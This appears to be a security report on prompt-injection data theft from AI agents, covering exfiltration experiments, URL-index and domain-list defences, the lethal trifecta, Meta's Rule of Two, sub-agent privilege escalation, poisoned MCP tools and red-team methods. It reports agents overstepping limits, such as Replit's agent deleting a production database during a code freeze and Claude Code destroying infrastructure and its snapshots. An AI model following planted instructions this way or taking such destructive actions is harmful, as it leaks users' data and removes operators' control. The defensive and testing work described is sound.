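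A request reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%, and in none of the control runs. When the instruction on the page was to make a single request, the rate was about 99%, and the instruction's position made almost no difference. In 95% of the successful attacks, the assistant's final answer looked normal, so a filter that checked only the answer would have missed them.

Splitting the secret lowered the rate to about 77%, because the small model had to keep track of several steps. Splitting is meant to evade filters that look for a complete secret in one request. The first request contained sensitive data in 97% of the single-request runs but only 26% of the split runs. However, Lan and colleagues report that sensitive data appeared somewhere in the first three requests in 16% of split runs. The first three requests include the first one, so this figure cannot be below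 26%, and at least one of the two is wrong. They define a measure for how often all four fragments arrived but give no result for it, so it is unclear how often an attacker would have recovered the whole secret.

They then tested defences on the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each condition:

| Defence | Runs with a recorded attempt | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
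| System prompt forbidding instructions from web content | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 57% | 57% |
| List of allowed domains | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses ("redirect detection") | 83% | 0% |
| Block on words such as "password" in the URL | 23% | 0% |
| Block on random-looking values in the URL | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

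In the allowed-domains test, the model tried to leak the secret every time, and the runtime blocked every attempt. But the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was clearly not on the list, so the test shows only that the list works against an attacker who controls nothing on an approved site.

The other network results are weaker evidence. "Redirect detection" blocked numeric addresses, certain domain endings and paths containing words such as "collect", but it did not follow redirects. The sample attack in the paper has "collect" in its path. The results for the two filters on the URL's contents are even harder to interpret. These filters act after the model has written its request, so it isn't clear why they would reduce the number of attempts. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when it is monitored, but they don't describe anything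 that would have revealed the filter to it. The runtime may have recorded attempts differently when these filters were on.

Lan and colleagues describe the attack as both a confused deputy problem and a form of SSRF. They argue that the deputy in a traditional case such as Hardy's is confused about whom it is serving, whereas the agent is confused about what the user wanted.

They call the SSRF side "LLM-mediated SSRF". The attacker only writes text that leads the model to compose the whole request. They consider this more powerful than ordinary SSRF because the attacker can describe the goal in plain language without knowing the tool's format. It is also less dependable, since the model has to comply. The attacker wants the private text in the prompt, and the request sends it to the attacker's own public server, so a fetcher's checks for internal addresses don't block it.

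The 88% figure is weak evidence about current commercial products. Lan and colleagues tested one small model with a minimal system prompt and put the secret directly in its context, and they acknowledge that this favours the attacker. They also argue that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they did not test any. By contrast, OpenAI reports in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. OpenAI gives no overall rate, and it built a check outside the model for attacks the model does not refuse.

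### Why a list of trusted domains is not enough

The allowed-domains list was very effective in the experiment, but OpenAI gives two reasons not to rely on restricting an agent to well-known sites. Many legitimate sites have redirects, so a link that starts on a trusted domain can end on an attacker's server. People also use far more of the web than any list covers, so a strict list produces constant warnings.

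A trusted site can also collect data for an attacker without redirecting anywhere. Willison has recorded several cases in which the list worked as written and the data still got out:

- Superhuman, an email product, allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. A form can store data sent to it in a URL, so an attacker's form received the contents of a user's emails.
- Google's coding tool Antigravity restricted its browser to a list of domains, but the default list included webhook.site, a service that lets anyone record incoming requests.
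- Salesforce still allowed images from a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers bought the domain and received data about sales leads.
- Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, could contact Anthropic's own programming interface. PromptArmor had the agent upload the user's files there with an attacker's key, which put them in the attacker's account. (This attack used an upload, but the list failed for the same reason.)

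In each case, the operator approved a domain name, but an outsider could control or read something behind it. *DelegateGuard* proved that capabilities cannot prevent this kind of leak to a permitted destination. Salesforce was able to audit its list, but the Google and Anthropic domains are harder to deal with because they have legitimate uses and anyone can open an account there. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* proposes fixing a similar weakness in Claude's code sandbox by allowing traffic only to the logged-in user's own account. The operator would have to recognise accounts, which it can do for its own service but not for every site on the web.

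### OpenAI's index of public URLs

OpenAI's rule, explained in January 2026, applies to the exact URL instead of the domain. OpenAI's crawler records public URLs as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT opens a link or loads an image automatically, it checks whether the URL is in the crawler's index. If it is, the request goes ahead. Otherwise, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

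A URL that was already public, independently of the conversation, is unlikely to contain the user's private data. An address the model has just composed from a customer's name will almost certainly not be in the index. The rule also makes redirects less of a problem, because the redirecting site has received no private data to pass on.

The index closed a gap in an earlier rule. By September 2025, ChatGPT opened URLs only as given and refused to add anything to them. The security company Radware got around this by supplying many ready-made links and having ChatGPT open them in an order that spelled out the data. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the company reported the attack to OpenAI on 26 September, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. After that, ChatGPT opened a link from an email only if the link was in a public index or the user had typed it, according to *ChatGPT falls to new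 data-pilfering attack*.

An attacker can learn private data from which links an agent chooses to open. If the agent may open any of *N* links, one visit can convey any one of *N* messages, and *k* visits in a known order can convey any one of *N*<sup>*k*</sup>. With 1,000 links and five visits, that is 10<sup>15</sup> possibilities, more than enough to encode a ten-digit phone number. A filter that inspects URLs one at a time won't detect the leak, because no single URL contains anything private.

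The index makes this harder, but an attacker can still use pages that the crawler has already recorded. Rehberger points out that anyone with a large website probably has enough of these pages, and he says OpenAI acknowledges the problem in its technical paper. He suggests storing each page for a few minutes or refusing to visit the same URL twice in a session. Either would prevent an attacker from reusing a small set of links, though an attacker with a larger set could still leak some data.

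OpenAI claims only that the rule keeps the agent from quietly leaking user data through the URL itself. The rule does not make a page's content trustworthy or stop a page from giving the agent harmful instructions. It also protects only the features that use it. Rehberger still worries that some OpenAI developers may not know to add it, as happened with the earlier check.

In March 2026 OpenAI described the mechanism under the name Safe Url. When Safe Url detects that a request would send information from a conversation to a third party, it either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. By then it covered page visits and bookmarks in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that compiles reports from many sources.

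### Anthropic's rule and the hole in it

Anthropic allowed its web_fetch tool to open URLs from the user's messages, from the results of tools that the developer runs, and from earlier web searches and fetches, but not URLs that Claude had composed itself. Checking this requires a record of the conversation but no index of the web, so a small company could build the same check into its own runtime.

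The check is only as reliable as those sources. When Anthropic released the tool in September 2025, Willison noted that applications often paste outside text, such as an email, into what the software treats as a user message. A URL in that email would then count as supplied by the user. In the documentation, Anthropic warned of "residual risk" and advised developers with sensitive data to limit the number of fetches, restrict the domains or turn the tool off.

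In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that Claude could leak data while following the rule that let it open URLs found on pages it had already fetched. He built a website of linked pages, with text that persuaded Claude to choose links that spelled out what it remembered about the user. According to Willison (2026), Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed the planted text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's fetcher, so a person checking the page would not have seen it.

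Anthropic removed web_fetch's ability to open links found inside fetched pages. It paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already identified the problem internally. That is plausible, since the documentation listed fetched pages as a permitted source of links and Radware had used the same idea against ChatGPT the year before. But if Anthropic knew, it left the vulnerability unfixed until an outsider reported it.

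After the fix, an attacker's page can no longer supply its own set of links. Search results are still a permitted source, so an attacker might try to get many pages into them, much as Rehberger describes for OpenAI's index. Under both companies' protections, the attacker now needs pages that a search engine or crawler has already found.

### What the rules cost users

OpenAI's index will miss some legitimate pages. A page published an hour ago may not be in it, and a document a colleague shared through a private link won't be. If the agent only needs some source for a fact, it can try another site without interrupting the user. But if the task is to check a particular citation, the agent has to open that link or leave the citation unchecked.

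Users who are asked to approve a link may approve one that leaks data. OpenAI objects to strict domain lists because frequent false alarms train people to click through warnings, and the same could happen with its own warning. Its post gives no figures for how often legitimate links trigger the warning or how often people dismiss it. Lan and colleagues also doubt that users can judge such requests, particularly when the planted text describes the leak as a routine check. Safe Url helps by showing what would be sent, so most people would recognise their own address in a URL, although few would recognise four characters of an API key.

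Anthropic's repaired rule produces no warnings, but it makes research slower. If a supplier's announcement links to a technical notice, the assistant can no longer open the notice directly from that link. It has to find the notice through a search, or the employee has to paste the link. Pasting also gives an attacker another way to get data out. A page could lead the assistant to compose a URL containing private data and ask the employee to paste it back. This could work because both companies treat a URL that the user enters as safe.

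OpenAI also offers a stricter option, Lockdown Mode, which Willison (2026) reports was becoming available on personal accounts. It limits outgoing requests to stop the last stage of a data theft, but turning it on presumably reduces what the agent can do on the web.

For the research assistant, the company can start by blocking outside images in answers and turning off link previews, since employees would lose little more than thumbnails. Restricting `fetch_url` would be more disruptive, because its purpose is to open links. A rule like Anthropic's is probably the practical choice, provided that the runtime counts only what the employee typed as a user message, and not the support tickets that `query_db` returns. The runtime also has to apply the rule before it looks up the host name, because the lookup itself could leak data, as it did from Amazon's sandbox.

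## How do tools and agents combine into larger attacks?

In the research assistant, `query_db` can read customer records but cannot send them outside the company, and `send_email` cannot read the records, so someone reviewing either tool alone might well approve it. An agent with both can read the records in one call and email them out in the next. Surapani and colleagues give a similar example, in which a policy may allow an agent to read a sensitive file or send an email but should not allow it to read the file and then send an email.

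### The lethal trifecta

The best-known test for such combinations is the "lethal trifecta". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, uses the name for an agent that has all of the following:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry stolen data.

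The planted text steers the agent, the private data is what the attacker wants, and the external communication delivers it. If the operator removes any one of these, the theft fails. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", considers removing one the only reliable protection. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because a determined attacker will look for one of the remaining 5%. He argues elsewhere that external communication is generally the easiest of the three to give up, since the agent stays useful without it.

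A single tool can take in untrusted text, access private data, and send that data out. GitHub's MCP server could read issues that anyone can file on a public project, read private code, and open pull requests that could leak that code. The Supabase server had the same problem. Noma Security, a security vendor, analyzed popular MCP servers and found that half of those that could communicate externally also had access to sensitive data and took in untrusted text, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026).

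Vendors have usually fixed their own products by blocking the channel through which data could leave. But Willison points out that MCP encourages users to connect tools from many sources, and no vendor can protect a combination that a user has assembled.

### Counting the paths

An operator can apply the trifecta by listing which tools supply each part. For the research assistant, a first attempt might look like this:

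| Part | Tools that supply it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | `fetch_url` (web pages), `query_db` (support tickets) | 2 |
| Private data | `query_db` (customer records), `run_code` (uploaded files) | 2 |
| Outward channel | `fetch_url`, `send_email`, `run_code` if its sandbox has network access | 3 |

Each theft path takes one entry from every row, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 paths. In one, a web page leads the agent to look up customers and email the list to the attacker. In another, which needs only two tools, a support ticket leads the agent to look up customers with `query_db` and put their names in a URL that it opens with `fetch_url`.

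If the company removes the sandbox's network access, 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths remain. If it also limits `fetch_url` to URLs that were already public, as OpenAI does with its index, 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 remain. `fetch_url` is still a source of untrusted text, because a public page can contain planted instructions. All four remaining paths end in `send_email`, so the company could next require an employee to approve every message to an outside address. No path could then be completed without human approval.

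### What the count leaves out

Going from 12 paths to 4 does not reduce the risk by two-thirds, because an attacker needs only one path. The four that remain are also probably the worst, since one email can carry the entire customer list. The count also doesn't measure how often the model follows planted text, which may differ between a web page and a support ticket.

The table is also incomplete. Uploaded files can contain planted instructions, as the CSV file did in BeyondTrust's demonstration, so there are three sources of untrusted text and 18 paths. Images in the assistant's answers are a fourth outward channel, which raises the total to 24. If the database account can write replies to tickets, as Supabase's could, that adds a fifth channel and raises the total to 30 paths, more than half of which the first attempt missed.

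The ways an agent can send data out are especially easy to overlook. Willison describes an attack on the agent in Notion 3.0, a workplace product. The agent's search tool accepted URLs as well as search terms. Hidden text in a PDF led the agent to put a client list into a URL and "search" for it, which sent the list to the attacker's server. A developer could easily have listed a tool called "search" only as a way to bring text in.

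Blocking one tool from an action also achieves little if another tool can perform it. By default, the file-reading tools in Google's Antigravity refused to open files that a project had excluded from version control. In PromptArmor's demonstration, one of those files held cloud credentials, and the model read it with a shell command after the file-reading tools refused. A browser sub-agent, which the first agent could direct, then sent the credentials out. The research assistant would have a similar weakness if somebody left the database password in its sandbox and the sandbox could connect to the database. `run_code` could then read customer records without passing through any check in `query_db`.

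### Damage without a leak

The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*. An attacker who steers an agent can also make it delete files, make payments or change records, and may not need to receive any data. In the job-posting attack by Pedro and colleagues, the agent replaced another user's email address without sending any private data out.

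Help Net Security describes several such cases. In one, an attacker used a malicious pull request to plant instructions in Amazon Q, a coding assistant, to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. In another, called DockerDash, instructions hidden in a software image's metadata led Docker's assistant to run an attacker's commands on a developer's machine, which required only untrusted text and a tool that executes code.

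Agents can also cause damage without an attacker. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database containing records on more than 1,200 executives during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Removing untrusted text from the agent's input would not have prevented the deletion.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the trifecta to cover changes as well as leaks. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

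- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision from a person or some other reliable check. Meta based the idea partly on the trifecta and partly on a rule for the Chromium browser. That rule, which Willison (2025) quotes from *Chromium Docs*, is that code should not combine untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

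Meta gives examples of agents that keep two properties and limit the third:

| Agent | Properties it keeps | How the developer limits the third |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | A person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent cannot visit URLs it has composed |
| Web research assistant | A and C | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in sessions, and the agent gets little private data |
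| Internal coding agent | B and C | Software filters the agent's inputs by who wrote them |

In the company's research assistant, `query_db` has both A and B because it can return an outsider's ticket as well as customer records. Any session that uses it therefore cannot include C. In such a session, the assistant cannot send email without approval, open URLs it has composed, give the sandbox network access or write to the database.

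Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. The assistant could first read a supplier's announcement on the web, then lose all its outward channels and write access before it queries the database. Text planted in the announcement would still be in the prompt, but the agent could no longer act on it outside the session. The switch has to be permanent for the rest of the session, because if outward communication came back after the query, the prompt would contain both the planted text and the customer records, and the text could lead the agent to send the records out.

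### What the Rule of Two misses

Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe". Willison objected that an agent with A and C can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

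The reply answers the objection only if the operator correctly identifies which systems matter. It also covers only harm to the agent's user, but ChatGPT's citation crawler could flood a stranger's website with requests without using private data or a sensitive system.

Meta itself lists other limits. The rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, so the Replit agent could have complied with it and still deleted the database. It also does not cover what Meta considers lower-consequence results of prompt injection, such as a false answer. A supervising user may also approve a harmful action without reading it.

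An operator can also misjudge property A. In the ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce's agent, an outsider used a public web form to plant instructions in a customer record inside the company's own system. A company that trusted everything in its customer database would have classed that agent as having only B and C.

Neither test covers what somebody can learn by combining data that they are allowed to read. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has access to a calendar, location data, email and contacts, and may infer a relationship that is not revealed in any one of them. Database researchers have long known that several statistical queries, each harmless alone, can together reveal a protected value. Their remedies, such as adding noise to the answers, do not transfer directly to an agent that draws on many kinds of text.

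### When one agent passes a task to another

Developers often divide work between a main agent and several sub-agents, each with its own tools. This can look like a good way to satisfy the Rule of Two, because no single agent then needs every property. Surapani and colleagues show how it can fail, in the invoice example introduced earlier. The example is an illustration and not a real incident. It has six steps:

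1. A user authorizes the main agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The main agent reads a message that contains text from an outsider.
3. The text requests an action, such as forwarding data or making a payment.
4. The main agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent but leaves out the restriction that the task was read-only.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
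6. The payment service can identify the caller, but it cannot tell that an outsider's email caused the main agent to exceed what the user had authorized.

The main agent has A and B, since it reads outsiders' messages and a private inbox but cannot pay anyone. The finance agent has B and C, and takes instructions only from another agent. Each complies with the Rule of Two on its own, but together they turned an outsider's request into a payment. Meta permits a task to use all three properties if the agent starts a new session with a fresh prompt, as a sub-agent usually does. But the first message in that prompt may contain the attacker's request. An operator who applies the rule to several agents must therefore also treat messages from any agent that has read untrusted text as untrusted.

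Step 6 is hard to repair at the payment service. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorized. Step 4 is a better place to intervene. Surapani and colleagues argue that authority should narrow at each handover, so that a sub-agent with a reading task never receives permission to write. SEAgent and *DelegateGuard* are attempts to enforce such limits.

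### Content that gains rank

Planted text can also gain influence when it moves between agents. Models learn to rank user messages above text from tools. But when a main agent delegates a task, the runtime often starts a new conversation for the sub-agent and inserts the task as a user message. The main agent wrote that message and may have copied planted text into it from a file, which gives that text the rank of a user message. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this *instruction privilege escalation*.

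Here the runtime has attached the wrong label to the text, so even a model that applied the ranking perfectly would follow the planted instruction. This differs from the role confusion that Ye and colleagues studied, in which a model misjudges where text came from even though the text is labeled correctly.

He and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's Codex and the model GPT-5.5. An attacker's code repository contained instructions to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the machine. The server's source code made its purpose plain. When the main agent read the instructions in a file, it inspected the server and declined to start it, but when the instructions led it to delegate the job, the sub-agent started the server.

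They then turned on automatic permission review, in which a second model examines each proposed action and the conversation that led to it. The reviewer correctly rated the action as high risk, but approved it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The user had approved nothing, but the reviewer had relied on the same mislabelled message as the sub-agent.

Planted text can gain even more authority if a coding agent can write standing instructions for a custom sub-agent. Text that ends up in those instructions has roughly the authority of a system prompt the next time the sub-agent runs.

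He and colleagues tested both routes on the runtimes of six coding agents. They set 13 objectives for the attacker, including data theft, tampering, disruption and remote code execution:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Objectives achieved with unrestricted execution | All 13 on all six runtimes |
| Objectives achieved under automatic review | All 13 on all three runtimes that offer it |
| Mean success rate once text had risen to user rank | 97.3% |
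| Mean success rate per attempt for system rank | 80.3% |

The two percentages are not comparable. The 97.3% counts only attempts in which the main agent passed the text on, giving it user rank. An attack's chance of succeeding from start to finish is therefore lower than 97.3%, unless the main agent always delegates.

A company that uses only one agent may still have this problem. He et al. got the same effect with persistent goals and scheduled tasks, which some runtimes store and later reinsert as user messages. The fix belongs in the runtime, which would need to record where each piece of text came from and keep that record when it builds a new prompt.

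### How much the common frameworks confine

If planted text does take over an agent, the damage depends on how much authority the agent holds. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined what common frameworks do to limit it by default, on the assumption that an attacker controls everything the model writes. They considered four threats:

- an agent misuses authority that it legitimately holds;
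- an attacker steals a credential and uses it elsewhere;
- planted text leads an agent to use permissions beyond its task;
- an attacker takes over a sub-agent that holds more authority than its task requires.

| System | How they examined it | Default protection |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Ran it with a scripted agent | None against any of the four |
| CrewAI | Inspected the code | None against any of the four |
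| AutoGen | Inspected the code | None against any of the four |
| MCP's authorization rules | Read the specification | Partial, against stolen credentials only |

MCP's rules tie each access token to one server, so a thief cannot use a stolen token at another. They do not narrow authority when one agent delegates to another, or record the chain of delegation. Two of the paper's tables disagree on how far MCP covers key rotation, revocation and audit logs, so those details are uncertain. The finding about LangGraph agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's audit, and again concerns missing features rather than bugs.

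Real deployments can be weaker than the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues, which found that more than 40% of 7,973 live remote MCP servers offered tools without authentication.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program that stands between agents and tools and checks every call. It gives each sub-agent a short-lived token whose permissions can only be narrower than those of the token before it. They simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 when the main agent passed on its own credential, but an average of 1.5 with the broker.

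The size of that difference means little, because Dantuluri and Sundi chose the size of the environment. They acknowledge this, and emphasise instead that with the broker a sub-agent's reach depends on its task and does not grow with the system. They used no live model and have not yet built the broker into any of the frameworks. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

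In the invoice example, a broker would stop the payment if the finance agent's token came from the user's read-only task. But an attacker could still misuse the remaining 1.5 actions. If the user had asked the agents to pay the invoices, the finance agent would need a token for payments, and an outsider's text might still change which account gets the money. To prevent that, the token would also have to name the payee.

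### Poisoned tool descriptions

Planted text can also arrive in a tool's description, which is part of the prompt. On an MCP server, the publisher writes that description. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) explains that the host, the application that runs the agent, collects the descriptions from all connected servers into one list and sends it to the model with the user's question.

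One tool's description can affect how the model calls a different tool. Suppose an employee connects the research assistant to a currency converter from an unknown publisher. The converter's description could include an instruction to copy every outgoing message to an extra address. If the model follows it, the runtime makes an ordinary call to `send_email`, with valid arguments and the company's own account. The converter does not have to run, so a log of tool calls would show nothing unusual about it. Nothing checks the recipients in the call against those the employee asked for.

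The path count should therefore include every tool from an untrusted publisher as a source of untrusted text, even one that only does arithmetic. Attackers can also use parts of a server other than its descriptions. *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* assembles 114 proof-of-concept malicious MCP servers and argues that earlier classifications overlooked attacks that chain several parts, such as a tool's description, argument format and responses.

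It is hard to say how common poisoned tools are. Between July and October 2026, the security company OX Security examined 542,207 open-source components, including MCP servers and skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for particular tasks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the MCP servers OX flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, while 16% contained code that runs during installation or loading, a more traditional sign of malware. Among the flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%, and 44% contained instructions to send data out.

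These are shares of the flagged components, so they do not mean that one MCP server in five is poisoned. They suggest that a scanner looking only for malicious code would miss many harmful skills. OX sells software security, which gives it an interest in alarming results. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* describes OX's earlier claim that a flaw in MCP put 200,000 servers at risk. Anthropic disputed this, saying that the behaviour was expected and required the user's explicit permission.

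A company can read a tool's description before connecting the tool, but the publisher may change it later. Help Net Security notes that some set-ups fetch the newest version of an MCP server every time the agent loads. The runtime could keep a copy of each approved description and refuse any tool whose description has changed. That would catch tools that turned malicious after approval, but not those that were malicious from the start. OX reports that 82% of the malicious servers were already malicious in the first version it observed.

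## How do red teams list an agent's tools and their authority?

The first count of theft paths in the research assistant missed more than half of them, so a company can't rely on listing the tools it remembers connecting.

A *red team* is a group that a company authorizes to attack its own systems. To find an agent's tools, the red team collects lists from several sources and investigates any differences between them. It then records what each tool can do in an *authority inventory*, a table that also covers the automatic components around the agent.

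### Permission to test

A company's permission may not be enough for a red team to test its agent's tools. *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It* (Stevens, 2026) describes a typical internal agent with four tool servers. Google runs the server for the company's data, the ticketing vendor runs the one for tickets, and the company runs the other two, for documents and email. A tester who plants text in a ticket is therefore also testing the vendor's system.

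The tester and the company should agree in writing which systems and accounts the test may touch, and who can stop it. It is best to test a copy of the agent that uses invented data. The copy also needs a spending limit, because the tester will run it many times. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour, with no attacker involved.

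### Collecting the declared tools

The tester starts with the agent's configuration files and source code. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, says in *AI Agent Configuration* that these files define an agent's tools, credentials for outside services, system prompt and settings, which is why attackers look for them too. Some companies also keep a registry of approved tools. AWS recommends a version-controlled registry that lists each tool's permissions, the sensitivity of its data and when its approval expires.

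The list should include every tool a server offers, even if the developers meant the agent to use only some of them. In Stevens's example, Google's data server has six tools, and only one can change data. The agent is supposed to use a read-only alternative, but if its account has permission to run the tool that changes data, an attacker might get the agent to run it. Stevens therefore relies on the account's permissions to stop the agent from running that tool.

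### Asking the agent

An attacker without access to the configuration can ask the agent what tools it has, a method listed in MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration*. The answer may reveal where the private data is and how to get it out. *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, part of OpenClaw's threat model, rates the remaining risk from such questions as low, which is reasonable because a list of tool names doesn't give anyone access.

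A tester should also ask the agent to list its tools, from an account in each user role, but should not treat the answer as complete. The model's only information about its tools is what the runtime has put in its prompt, and its answer may omit a real tool or include an invented one. The list can also change during a session. In *Otto Support*, a deliberately vulnerable support system that the security company Bishop Fox built for practice, the server decides which tools to show based on the session's current role. When the agent is talking to a new visitor, its list doesn't include the tools that appear after login.

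A complete list of tool names leaves out most of what the tester needs. The description of `query_db` might mention customer records but not whether the database account can change them, and `fetch_url` doesn't come with a description of its server's network.

A tester can connect directly to an MCP server and request its tool list without involving a model. This avoids any mistakes a model might make in listing the tools, but the server may still hide some from the tester's role.

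### Checking traffic and logs

Next the tester uses the agent for ordinary tasks and compares its tool calls with the logs and the network traffic. MCP does not specify what a server should record, so the level of detail in the logs depends on the developer. Bishop Fox gave Otto Support two logs to show the difference. In one example, the agent opened an internal page that held an administrator's temporary token. The minimal log contained the tool's name, the session and the status "ok", as it would for a public web page. The full log also included the address, a label marking it as internal, and a record that the agent had not forwarded the user's own token.

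The full log had gaps too. For one debugging tool, it recorded only that somebody had used it, because the tool takes no arguments. The password-reset tool wrote temporary passwords to a separate file that the logging system didn't cover.

Network records can fill some of these gaps. The tester matches each outgoing request to a tool call, and any request left over probably came from a component that acts on its own.

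### Components that act without a tool call

Citation fetchers, link previews and image loaders are the components most likely to produce unmatched requests. The tester can trigger them by having the assistant cite a page, include an image in an answer and post a link in a chat. The tester can also follow the model's output through the code to every program that displays, stores or processes it. This search can find components that no list of tools would include, such as OpenAI's log viewer, which loaded images from logged answers.

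The software that connects an agent to its tools can send requests too. *MCP Security Research* describes a flaw in the standard MCP client libraries that also affected Claude Desktop and Claude Code. An MCP server that requires a login can give the client an address for the login details. The client fetched whatever address it was given, so a malicious server could make it send blind requests to other machines before the agent had called any tool.

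Some of a tool's authority comes from the machine or account it runs on. Bishop Fox's article on supply-chain risks describes a module in Otto Support that lists what a hostile MCP server could read on a developer's computer as soon as the server starts. Unit 42 found a similar problem in the default cloud role from Amazon's AgentCore starter toolkit. An attacker who took over one agent could use that role to read other agents' memories and run every code interpreter in the account, although neither ability would appear in the first agent's list of tools.

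### The authority inventory

Suppose the tester has examined the research assistant as the company first installed it. The database account turns out to have permission to reply to tickets, the sandbox has a cloud role, and employees read the answers in a chat application that shows images and link previews. The inventory might look like this:

| Component | Credential | Principal | Network reach | Data read | Effects written | Who can influence the arguments | Can the effect be undone? |
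|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `query_db` | Database password | The assistant, whoever asks | The database | All customer records and tickets | Replies to tickets | Employees; authors of tickets, web pages and uploaded files | Only until a customer reads the reply |
| `send_email` | Mail account | The assistant, whoever asks | Any email address | None | Messages from the company | The same | No |
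| `fetch_url` | None | The fetcher's server | Public web; internal pages without a login | Pages it opens | Requests that can carry data or trigger actions | The same | No |
| `run_code` | Cloud role | The sandbox | Cloud storage; name lookup | Uploaded files; storage the role can open | Files in the sandbox and in storage | The same | Files, if there is a backup; leaks, no |
| Image loader | Possibly browser cookies | The employee | Whatever the employee's computer can reach | Images | Requests that can carry data | Anyone who can influence the answer | No |
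| Link preview | None | The chat application's server | Public web | Page titles and thumbnails | Requests that can carry data | Anyone who can influence the answer | No |

The principal here is the user or account that the receiving system treats as the requester. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends that each agent have its own identity, a named owner and a stated purpose. The owner is worth adding to the inventory because someone has to fix the problems the tester finds.

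The credential column should also give each credential's type and lifetime. Okta's *Threat Research* found that three in four plugins for Microsoft's Security Copilot can use a long-lived API key. Others send a username and password with every request, which rules out multi-factor authentication for that account.

If different people control different arguments of a tool, the tester should list each argument separately. In `send_email`, for example, an attacker who controls the recipient can do much more than one who controls only the subject line. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which trains agents against simulated attacks, includes planted instructions that change a call's recipients, targets, scope or permissions.

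The last column is easy to fill in too optimistically, because a backup makes an effect reversible only if the agent's own credentials can't delete that backup. Bishop Fox mentions a March 2026 incident in which Claude Code, which had permission to manage an organisation's cloud infrastructure, ran a command that took the infrastructure down and destroyed the automated snapshots as well.

### What to test first

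Testing a component is most urgent when an outsider can influence its arguments, it can reach something valuable, and nobody can undo its effects. Outsiders can influence the arguments of every component in this inventory, because the text of a ticket stays in the prompt and may affect any later call. The testing order therefore depends on what each component can reach and whether its effects can be undone.

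The tester would probably start with a ticket that leads the assistant to read customer records and email them out. `query_db` can read every record, `send_email` can reach any address, and nobody can recall the message. The tester would then test `fetch_url` and the image loader, which can leak less at a time but may do so unnoticed. A false reply to a customer's ticket is less serious unless it contains private data.

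`run_code` is harder to rank because its priority depends on what its role can access. It belongs at the top if the role is as broad as the one Unit 42 found, but lower down if the role can open only an empty storage folder.

How long a test takes also affects when to run it. A tester needs only a few minutes to log in as a junior employee and ask for customer records, so it makes sense to do that on the first day even if other risks rank higher.

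### Proving a finding without causing harm

Once the tester has chosen a path, they need evidence that the effect happened, preferably without exposing real data. They can put a *dummy secret*, an invented record or password that occurs nowhere else, in the test database and check whether it turns up in an outgoing email, a ticket or a web request. An exact search can miss a secret that the agent has encoded or split into pieces, as in Lan and colleagues' experiment, so the tester should also read the requests. A dummy password should open nothing, or only an empty account that records each login.

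A *listener* is a server that the tester controls and that logs every request. If the agent's server contacts it, the tester knows that the request left. Each trial needs its own address, because a link preview or virus scanner may open the same link and be mistaken for the agent. The tester should also record DNS lookups, since data can leave through a lookup even when the connection fails.

A public listener doesn't show that the server can reach internal addresses. For that, the tester needs another listener inside the test network.

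Other effects need a harmless substitute for the real service. A test mail server can accept every message and deliver none, and a mock payment service can record transfers without moving money, like the simulated one Mellafe Zuvic used. A substitute may accept a request that the real service would reject, so the report should give separate rates for the agent's attempts and for successful actions, and say which service received the requests.

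Help Net Security describes a real test in which testers from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, persuaded a company's internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorized security test. They gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. GitHub was an approved domain, so the assistant could copy sensitive internal code to the testers' account. Even with the code going to their own account, the test needed more care, because invented code would have proved the same thing without moving the company's own.

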